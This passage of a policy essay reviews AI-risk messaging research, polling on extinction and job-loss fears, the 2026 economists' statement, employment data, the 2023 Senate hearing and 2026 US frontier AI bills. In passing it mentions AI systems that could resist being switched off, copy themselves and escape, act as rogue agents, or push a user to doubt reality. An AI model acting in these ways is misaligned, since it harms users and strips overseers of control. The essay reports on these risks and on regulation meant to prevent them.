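The ranking is only relative, so some messages would have come last even if all 18 could have persuaded people to sign a petition. Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

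The claim in the study's abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is overstated. Existential risk ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups. Still, it did badly among people of most ages and political views, and different wording probably wouldn't have made it rank first.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The test didn't check any of these, but one result counts against the first, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality. Lack of personal connection fits this result better, since people have seen pictures of Hiroshima but have never seen an AI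 takeover.

In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the risk of job loss to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may therefore respond by taking a course rather than by contacting a senator.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, published a later preregistered trial in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition. Extinction mobilised people least in both studies. The results for job losses differed, perhaps because Seismic didn't test messages about the environment, or because Britons and Americans respond differently.

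Both organisations did this work to help campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues write that campaigners "need to mobilize the public", and Social Change Lab, in its proposal on the fundraising website Manifund, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders could "use immediately". That doesn't make the results wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues even note that AI safety campaigners, themselves included, will find the paper's result counterintuitive, since warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they argued at length that extinction was a poor message before they reported the test, so it would be good if someone with no strategy to defend repeated the test.

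Neither study measured which danger is greater. A message about jobs may persuade people because most of them have had a job and can imagine losing it. In the early 1960s, many Americans feared that automation would cause mass unemployment, which didn't happen.

### Whether public concern is steady or falling

Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. Other campaigners, citing the Seismic Foundation, say it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Seismic describes a single round of fieldwork, in June 2025, so the 67% probably comes from another survey with different questions or in different countries, in which case comparing the two figures can't show that concern fell.

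Following one question over time is a better way to look for a trend. The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 43% by November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in late 2024 (MarketingProfs), then rose again during 2025 (YouGov).

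By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity depended much more on politics than it had in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Answers to broader questions about AI have followed a similar pattern or changed less. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good also fell and then recovered. Answers to Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life have barely changed since 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

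| Share of Americans | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46%, later 43% | 36% | Rising after March | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Fear of extinction appears to be falling if 2023 is compared with 2024, but rising if the comparison starts in 2024. Pew's figures can fairly be called steady, unlike YouGov's.

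On 30 September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 46%, because it is easier to worry that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published twelve days earlier, also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

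In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers when asked about that separately. One respondent, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

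Worry about jobs has also grown. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. But people seem less worried about their own work. In the YouGov survey from late 2024, 72% were not concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI.

None of this shows that either worry decides how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since the question measured how voters rank AI against other issues, not whether it worries them. But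 a politician who reads only the 73% figure could easily overestimate how many votes the issue would win.

### Whether to campaign on jobs

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. The article, which uses "normies" to mean people outside the field, describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and a daughter at college is thinking of dropping out to work in construction. Few such families would attend a protest about superintelligence, but they might join a movement that also took their own worries seriously.

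John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, favours this approach. Extinction is his main concern, but he thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will pass laws on AI sooner or later, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. If safety campaigners stay away, he expects their concerns to be left out. A broad coalition could also attract people who reject the arguments about extinction risk. One sceptic wrote online that they would never join a movement about extinction alone but would join one about harms they could see.

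The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a badly run popular campaign could damage what he sees as the movement's best assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. For example, the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement but parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

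Leicht mainly fears that a movement campaigning on every concern about AI will win laws that leave out extinction. For example, a coalition of unions and safety campaigners might get Congress to fund retraining and to require 90 days' notice before a company replaces staff with AI. The unions would have what they wanted and might then leave the coalition. Nobody would have to test a model or report a dangerous incident, and the safety campaigners would have used up much of their influence.

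How likely this is depends on the law. Slower AI development would help both groups, because it would give workers more time to adjust and researchers more time to work on alignment. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. Leicht's objection would apply much less to a jobs campaign that asked for a slowdown than to one that asked for retraining.

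Children may be a better subject than jobs for a coalition of this kind. Requiring companies to test chatbots before teenagers use them would take testers, standards and a regulator, which a government could later apply to more dangerous systems. Britain's Online Safety Act grew out of public anger about harm to children on social media, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Seismic's three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. But testing a chatbot for bad advice is very different from testing whether an AI system would resist being switched off, and one British law is a weak precedent.

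Readers who replied to the article on Transformer raised two further problems. One wrote that unemployment is a problem of governance, not safety. Katja Grace, who thinks unemployment and extinction are often the same risk, would disagree. Another reader warned that tying AI safety to left-wing causes would make it a partisan issue and lose the support of the right, which any law would need while Republicans hold the White House. YouGov's figures suggest this may already be happening, although the campaigners aren't necessarily the cause.

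### A proposal to use unrest over automation

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, go much further than Sherman or McCoy. They want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to prevent extinction, and they think mass job losses could create the political pressure needed to get one.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose that it might be better to let small AI accidents happen and use them as warnings, because if engineers prevent every one, the public may never become frightened enough to support a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that this would mean allowing serious harm for an uncertain benefit. Companies could also describe each accident as a glitch they have fixed, and, if Bostrom is right, the most dangerous AI might give no warning at all.

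They argue that job losses would be harder to explain away. Unions already have millions of members, as well as contacts abroad, and small businesses might join them. Once enough people were angry, campaigners could turn that anger into support for a worldwide ban that froze AI at a level where it could take no more jobs. Such a ban would "incidentally" protect humanity from extinction.

This works only if the job losses come fast. If they come slowly, governments can make small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills, much as people did in Seismic's focus groups. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that safety campaigners might have reason, in the short run, to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

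They are frank about the problems:

- They call the strategy "ethically dubious", though less so than exploiting accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines.
- Mass unemployment could produce an authoritarian government instead of a ban, or add to the number of skilled, angry people willing to misuse AI.
- Unions would not trust campaigners who had done nothing to slow automation. Some campaigners would therefore have to speed it up while others befriended the unions, and the plan would fail if the public found out.
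- Dangerous AI might arrive before many people had lost their jobs.

On the last point, they reply that AI companies need revenue to keep their investors, so the companies have to sell products that automate work before they can afford to build anything deadly. That is plausible, but AI companies now take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and mass unemployment hasn't followed. The companies may be able to pay for very dangerous systems without first putting millions of people out of work.

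Public opinion gives the proposal limited support. A King's College London survey found that 57% of the British public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, but only one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. The plan's need for secrecy looks like a worse problem, partly because Sterri and Skjelbred have published the plan in a journal.

### Whether it is honest

Some people object to any campaign that leads with job loss when its organizers are mainly worried about extinction. The public doesn't know what it is joining, and supporters who find out later may feel used. AI safety already has a problem of this kind. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the field's stated motives when acting on those motives so often has the same results as seeking power.

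The usual answer is that campaigners can choose what to emphasise without lying. A doctor who worries mainly about cancer may talk to a smoker who is short of money about the cost of cigarettes. The cost is real, and the doctor would say that cancer is the main worry if asked. Campaigners can likewise talk about jobs in good faith if they believe the threat to jobs is real, want to help workers for the workers' own sake, and don't hide their concern about extinction. Sherman meets at least the last condition, since he tells reporters that extinction is his main concern.

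Sterri and Skjelbred's plan fails this test. Some of its campaigners would claim to be on the workers' side while their own allies pushed automation forward and opposed payments to people who lost their jobs. The plan would collapse if the workers learned about this, which is good evidence that they would not have agreed to it.

Campaigners could also mention both risks. A speaker at a union meeting can say that AI may take the members' jobs, that she is even more afraid of people losing control of it, and that she wants companies to slow down for both reasons. Seismic's results suggest that the part about losing control will win her fewer signatures, but nothing in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggests that it will make her listeners care less about their jobs.

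## The 2026 economists' statement "We Must Act Now"

AI safety campaigners were still debating whether to lead with jobs when economists issued a warning in which job loss was the only risk they named. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement called "We Must Act Now". It has only four sentences, which Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reprints in full. Their content is roughly this:

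- AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years.
- It could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include "large-scale job displacement" and the opportunities include much higher living standards.
- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

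Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, organised the statement. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, where he leads work on the economics of transformative AI, according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*.

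The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, and numbered nearly 2,000 within days. Silicon Canals lists several from AI companies, including OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They signed as individuals and did not commit their companies to anything.

Yoshua Bengio had also signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which didn't mention jobs. This time he gave an economic reason, saying in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) that leaving the matter to market forces risked "leaving most citizens behind".

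### What the signatories agreed on

The statement does not mention extinction or loss of control, and it proposes no specific policy. Readers worried about loss of control could take its word "guardrails" to include safety tests for dangerous systems, while readers worried about pay could take it to mean wage insurance.

The forecasts are also easy to accept, because they are only about what AI "may" or "could" do. The economists in Karger's study, who gave rapid AI progress an average chance of 14%, could have signed without changing their estimates, and so could the economists in the Wall Street Journal survey who expected no net change in jobs. The signatures show that many economists think a huge disruption is worth preparing for, but not that they expect one.

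Daron Acemoglu signed even though his estimate of AI's effect on productivity is among the lowest. He helped revise the text and said he couldn't have signed the first version. He cared most about the ending, on steering AI to complement people. In a post that Axios quotes, he described the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as a plan to push people out of worthwhile jobs. People from companies that are trying to build such intelligence signed the same sentence, though they can hardly have meant the same thing by it as Acemoglu did.

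Axios attributes the broad agreement to the organisers' decision to keep the text short and vague. A more specific statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures. For example, some signatories want developers to convince a regulator that a powerful model is safe before they release it, but others might not have signed a statement that proposed this. The broad agreement brought the statement national news coverage. But because the text is vague, a politician can support almost any policy on AI and work by citing the 16 Nobel laureates who signed it.

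The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign partly for this reason. He wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that the organisers might later publish detailed proposals and that few people would check who had signed only the first statement.

### The objection that nobody yet knows what to do

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, complained on X that policymakers would have to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He expanded on this in a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Economists normally expect anyone who proposes a regulation to identify a market failure, meaning a reason why people's own choices lead to a bad result, and show that the regulation would fix it. Cochrane saw no such argument in the statement.

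He also thought the signatories had picked the wrong danger. People displaced by earlier machines found other things to do, and he ranked cyberattacks and dangers nobody has thought of above job loss. He wanted governments to respond to unemployment from AI only if and when it happened, because he worried that early intervention would mostly protect existing firms and ways of working.

Korinek had argued the opposite in the launch announcement from Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab. He said societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

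Who is right depends on the policy. US unemployment insurance leaves out many new graduates because they haven't worked long enough to qualify. Fixing that would take time and would help people who can't find a first job, whether or not AI is the cause, so there is little to lose by starting early. Cochrane's objection is much stronger against rules that make it hard to dismiss staff. Employers hesitate to hire people they can't easily dismiss, so such rules could make it harder for displaced workers to find new jobs.

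A worker who loses a job to a cheaper machine has lost out to ordinary competition, which economists don't usually count as a market failure, though it is hard to buy insurance against your whole occupation disappearing. Loss of control fits the definition better, because a company that releases a system it can't control endangers billions of people who never agreed to the risk and whom it could never compensate. By Cochrane's own standard, regulation may therefore be easier to justify for loss of control, which the signatories left out, than for the job loss they named. Cochrane doesn't draw that conclusion. He expects that a regulator with the power to approve models in advance would use it to censor what chatbots can say.

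Smith objected mainly to the idea of steering AI, arguing that inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or make them more useful, and that experts are not much better at it. Geoffrey Hinton once predicted that AI would soon replace human radiologists, but hospitals went on to hire more of them at higher pay. Smith agreed that AI is a severe security threat and that governments must act on it. Like Cochrane and many AI risk researchers, he ranks another danger above job loss, but neither he nor Cochrane was arguing about extinction.

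Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, declined to sign the statement. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he rewrote it to put the benefits before the risks. He kept the call to understand the economics of AI but replaced the part about steering with a call to build the ability to respond quickly. One reader replied that this assumes institutions can catch up with something that moves faster than they can legislate.

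### Why economists changed their minds

In April 2026 the New York Times described economists as usually close to dismissive of forecasts of AI job losses, in an article the Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Economists tended to blame high interest rates when young graduates struggled to find work, and they often suspected companies that attributed layoffs to AI of covering up bad management.

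Alex Imas of the University of Chicago changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could work through a problem step by step. Others changed theirs in early 2026, after trying AI agents that write software or carry out tasks on their own. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution realised that AI could now do the basic research she used to hire students to do. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that recent advances had made Acemoglu, too, more worried about near-term disruption.

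The economists were reacting to what AI could do, not to a rise in unemployment. Similarly, AI researchers took superintelligence more seriously once computers had learned to recognise pictures. This is a reasonable way to form a view about the future, but the number of famous signatories is therefore little evidence of what AI has done to jobs so far.

The companies' own forecasts were also harder to ignore. In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was about 4% in mid-2026, in a labour force of roughly 167 million, so a rise to 10–20% would put about 10 to 27 million more people out of work.

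Many economists dismissed this and similar predictions from Silicon Valley. Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab said people were paying too much attention to what the technology could do and not enough to whether anyone would use it. She pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have switched to digital ones.

Korinek thought the scepticism also arose because many colleagues avoided extreme scenarios, such as AI that is better than people at every task. He called this impulse "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea". The most extreme of his own September scenarios has unemployment at 11.9%, which is within Amodei's range.

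### What the employment figures show

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from Brynjolfsson's own group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers at a fixed set of firms. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work AI could do or help with. A junior programmer's job is highly exposed by this measure, unlike a roofer's.

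| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35–40 | +11% |
| Aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, in the two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, in the other three fifths | +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. But they report that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with young workers' employment in other occupations. The last two rows show that for every 100 young workers in each group in 2022, there are now 89 in exposed occupations and 110 in the others, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

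The 19% is a difference between two groups of young workers, not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, although everybody still has a job. This may partly explain why the employment rate for Americans aged 20 to 24 was, as Smith pointed out, about the same as before ChatGPT. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer may still be worse off.

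The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals or resignations. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. One explanation is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates offer, and worse at what people learn from years on the job.

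The gap has widened from 15% to 19% in about a year. Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different calculation, so comparing the headlines overstates how fast the gap is growing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so this could mean either that something else is wrong with the graduate job market or that graduate jobs are where AI has its effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have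 become more sensitive to the choice of method.

Timing is another problem. Brookings describes research by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out, when interest rates were rising. But higher rates can't easily explain why the gap kept widening long after they peaked, or why it is concentrated in occupations where AI replaces tasks. AI seems likely to account for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

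Even the word "exposed" has no agreed definition. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differed most on the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several measures and found the gap with each of them, so this result doesn't depend on one definition.

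### The Danish test

If AI is the reason young people are missing out on jobs, firms that use it would cut back on young staff more than firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because Denmark's statistics office can link survey answers to official records of pay and hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers.

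Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but it had fallen just as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots as at those that did. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on the average pay or hours of workers who used chatbots, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of daily users. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent it on other tasks at work.

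This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the fall in young people's employment, but the comparison has weaknesses. About 40% of workers at workplaces with no chatbot policy had used a chatbot at work, so the comparison group included AI users. AI could also reduce junior hiring at firms that haven't adopted it, either because they expect it to do the work soon or because they are losing customers to a rival that uses it.

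The data also end in December 2024, before the coding agents that changed many economists' minds. The study is therefore a better guide to the effects of early chatbots than to the effects of the AI that firms use now.

### France and Canada

The French evidence looks similar to the American evidence. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but that total staff numbers had not noticeably fallen. Earlier that year the bank had surveyed about 7,000 firms. Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and that firms expected it to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, concluded in June that it was too early to determine the total effect. It added that firms sometimes blame AI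 for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

The evidence that AI has reduced hiring is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. In November 2026 the agency reported no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Hiring of young people had fallen, including in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

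The Bank of Canada did find that people in highly exposed occupations faced a greater risk of unemployment than before. They were no more likely than others to leave or lose a job, but those out of work found it harder to get a new job. This can happen even while employment grows, if the number of people looking for such jobs grows faster than the number of jobs. But the bank measured the change from 2019, so some of it may have nothing to do with generative AI.

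### Why calm figures don't settle the argument

People on both sides can accept all these findings, partly because the affected group is small. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 4% of a country's workforce and their number falls by 11%, total employment falls by about 0.4%. That is easy to miss in an economy that adds more jobs than that in a normal year. Someone has to look at a group such as 23-year-old programmers to see the drop, which could be the start of a larger decline.

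Another reason is that optimists and pessimists often made the same forecast for 2026. Suppose you initially consider two forecasters equally likely to be right. The first expects AI to cause no mass unemployment, and would have given a 95% chance that employment would look normal in 2026. The second expects mass unemployment around 2030, and would have given an 80% chance that employment would look normal in 2026. Now that employment does look normal, the probability that the first is right rises only from 50% to 54%.

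The figures are much stronger evidence against anyone who expected a collapse by now. If the second forecaster had given normal employment in 2026 only a 5% chance, the probability that the first is right would rise to 95%. The first year of Amodei's one-to-five-year range has passed without the unemployment he warned of, but the range runs until 2030.

Better evidence for deciding between the two views would include whether experienced workers in exposed jobs also begin to fall behind, and whether firms start dismissing people instead of just hiring fewer. Neither had appeared in the American data by June 2026. If young people's employment in exposed jobs recovered while AI kept improving and spreading, that would support the optimists' view.

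### What the new attention produced

Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reports that Brynjolfsson told the New York Times better data was one of his highest priorities. His lab now plans to update its main employment figures every month. Cochrane considers more research of this kind unnecessary because economists already write many papers about AI. But monthly payroll figures could show sooner than those papers whether his wait-and-see approach is still safe.

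Governments and companies have also begun to look at specific measures. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his administration to review possible early warning signs of disruption to the labour market, along with ideas such as subsidised jobs and worker-owned companies. Economists at Google DeepMind assessed eleven policies. Kinder has suggested wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job, and incentives for employers to hire young people. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards wants to overhaul unemployment insurance and help people who lose their jobs pay to move.

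Wage insurance and relocation money help people who have lost a job, but the main change in the American data is that fewer young people are being hired in the first place. A 23-year-old who has never worked as a programmer has no programmer's salary to insure. Of these proposals, the incentives to hire young people would help her most directly.

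## Jobs and extinction in the US Congress, 2023 and 2026

Wage insurance, hiring incentives and most of the other ideas that followed the economists' statement would need a law. So would compulsory tests for AI systems that might escape human control. Congress has been discussing job loss and loss of control since at least 2023.

### What senators asked in 2023

In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised the limitations of AI systems. Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that the displacement of millions of workers was perhaps his "biggest nightmare". Later he quoted a line Altman wrote in 2015 calling superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence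 of humanity". Blumenthal said Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and asked what Altman's own biggest nightmare was.

According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, Altman answered that he expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and he advised senators to think of GPT-4, then his company's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Montgomery described IBM's training courses. Marcus thought machines would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, but he doubted that employment was Altman's worst fear and pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

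Altman replied that he feared his industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, who asked about elections. Nobody asked what the harm would be, how it could come about or how likely Altman thought it was.

So Altman shares the blame for the misunderstanding. He had two chances to say that he had meant extinction and didn't, yet two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement about it. He may not have wanted to sound alarmist in front of people who could regulate his company, or he may have thought that extinction had little to do with a system as weak as GPT-4.

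Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, came closest to asking about extinction. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. His question was about people misusing AI rather than AI that nobody can control. After Altman listed his reforms, Kennedy asked him whether he would be qualified to run the new agency and whether he made a lot of money.

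Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Blumenthal answered that they had discussed bad actors who manipulate AI. Altman said it was appropriate to spend most of the time on current risks, but that Congress should also discuss what to do about more capable systems. Hawley then listed AI's possible harms: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. He asked whether he had missed anything, but went straight on to another question.

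Jobs did not get much attention either. Of the thirteen senators who questioned the witnesses, only Blumenthal asked about employment. Altman told him that softening the effect on workers would require "mostly action by government". No senator asked what action he meant, so the only proposal for displaced workers was training.

Most of the questions followed from the senators' other responsibilities. Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the committee that deals with election law, asked about tweets that send voters to fake polling places. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked how AI companies would pay songwriters. Chris Coons, who chaired the subcommittee on intellectual property, promised hearings on patents and copyright. The subcommittee holding the hearing covered privacy and technology law, and none of its members was responsible for asking about unemployment insurance or human survival.

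Even so, the witnesses and senators suggested many of the remedies that people now propose for extinction risk:

- Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable systems, with independent audits and safety tests. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape.
- Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall a product.
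- Hawley wanted to let people sue AI companies for harm.

Some version of each appears in at least one of the three main AI safety bills of December 2026. Congress could have begun drafting them in 2023 without settling whether Altman meant jobs. The confusion over his quotation kept senators from discussing the danger, but it can't by itself explain a delay of three and a half years.

### The warnings of September 2026

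The next round of warnings was explicitly about extinction. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees supported him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Samuel Marks thought it could happen within a few years.

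These posts are evidence of what some people at one company believe, but they contain no estimate of how likely extinction is. The typical researcher in AI Impacts' survey, who put the chance at 5%, might also have agreed that AI "could" kill everyone. Congress had not heard insiders say it so bluntly in public before.

Within days, dozens of members called for action. Most were Democrats, but views differed within both parties. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said the country needed AI to flourish. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. One senior Democrat on a House committee thought Coxon was wrong, and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions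 usually undermine their own credibility.

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as an issue to take up in 2027, if they won. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

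Legislators also had reason to ask what AI companies might gain from such warnings. A warning that AI could kill everyone advertises how powerful the product is. Rules meant to protect the public may also protect the leading companies, because a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a start-up can. Altman and Marcus both mentioned this danger in 2023. Hawley went further, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", which is why he preferred lawsuits.

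This suspicion fits Coxon poorly, because he gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left. It is more reasonable to suspect executives who stay and ask for rules. But suspicion is a better reason to check the details of a bill than to dismiss the danger, because a company can profit from a true warning.

### Three bills about catastrophe

The main safety bills began before Coxon's post. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the draft was 269 pages long, and its sponsors introduced the part on advanced AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, only seven weeks later. The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight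 of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The July text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers "catastrophic risk", the risk that a company's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon. Extinction would meet this threshold, but so would a chemical accident that killed 51 people. The bill's supporters therefore do not have to agree about extinction.

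*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under discussion by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

FRONTIER is the loosest because it has no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to check the models. SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use, even if a company uses them only for its own research.

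SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which many AI risk researchers expect to produce superintelligence. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

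The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as Kokotajlo's group expects, much of the law could take effect too late. The delay would matter much less on Erdil's longer timeline.

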